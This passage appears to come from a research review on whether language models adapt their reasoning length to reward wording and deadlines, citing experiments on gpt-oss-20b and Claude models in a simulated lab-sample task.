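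In the closest equivalent for a model, *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the same mathematics questions under two wordings, one that rewarded caution when uncertain and one that rewarded confident, concise answers. The cautious wording produced about 546 more characters of hidden reasoning, roughly a hundred words. At the high reasoning setting, the model was right in 19 of 24 runs with the cautious wording and 16 with the other, a difference that could easily be chance. At the medium setting, accuracy was the same. Asking for concise answers is also an instruction about style, so the extra length isn't good evidence that the model weighed a larger reward.

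Deadlines also give a model a reason to compute less. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) interprets earlier work as showing that models react to explicit signals of urgency, for instance by shortening their responses, but don't reliably take into account how much time has passed.

*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) is the closest test on current frontier models. Claude models decided whether to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point and accepting a bad one lost 1. If the answer missed the 2.1-second deadline, the system rejected the sample. In the main experiment, with Claude Haiku 5.5, no answer that used more than 150 thinking tokens arrived in time, although the late answers were worth about five times as much as the punctual ones. A model that took the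 deadline into account should have answered at once.

The prompt in that experiment allowed 60 seconds. Barazandeh and colleagues later ran Haiku and Claude Opus 5.5 with prompts that stated the true deadline, which was 2.1 or 10 seconds. The average gain from answers that arrived in time changed by at most an estimated 0.02 points, with margins of error of up to 0.048.

The stated deadline seems to have had no effect on Haiku, but the measure may be too coarse to detect one. On the same kind of decisions, Haiku delivered 0.062 points by 2.1 seconds with thinking on and 0.097 with it off. Even if the stated deadline had made Haiku stop thinking altogether, the gain would have risen by only about 0.035, which is within the margin of error. Counting the thinking tokens under each prompt would be a much more sensitive measure.

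Length alone wouldn't be enough either. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) points out that a person and a model could expect the same improvement from another step and still value it differently. It proposes assigning reasoning budgets at random to measure how much further computation helps. If researchers also randomly varied the points each question is worth, they could compare the extra tokens a model spends when the points double with the $0.69k$ extra tokens that doubling would justify.
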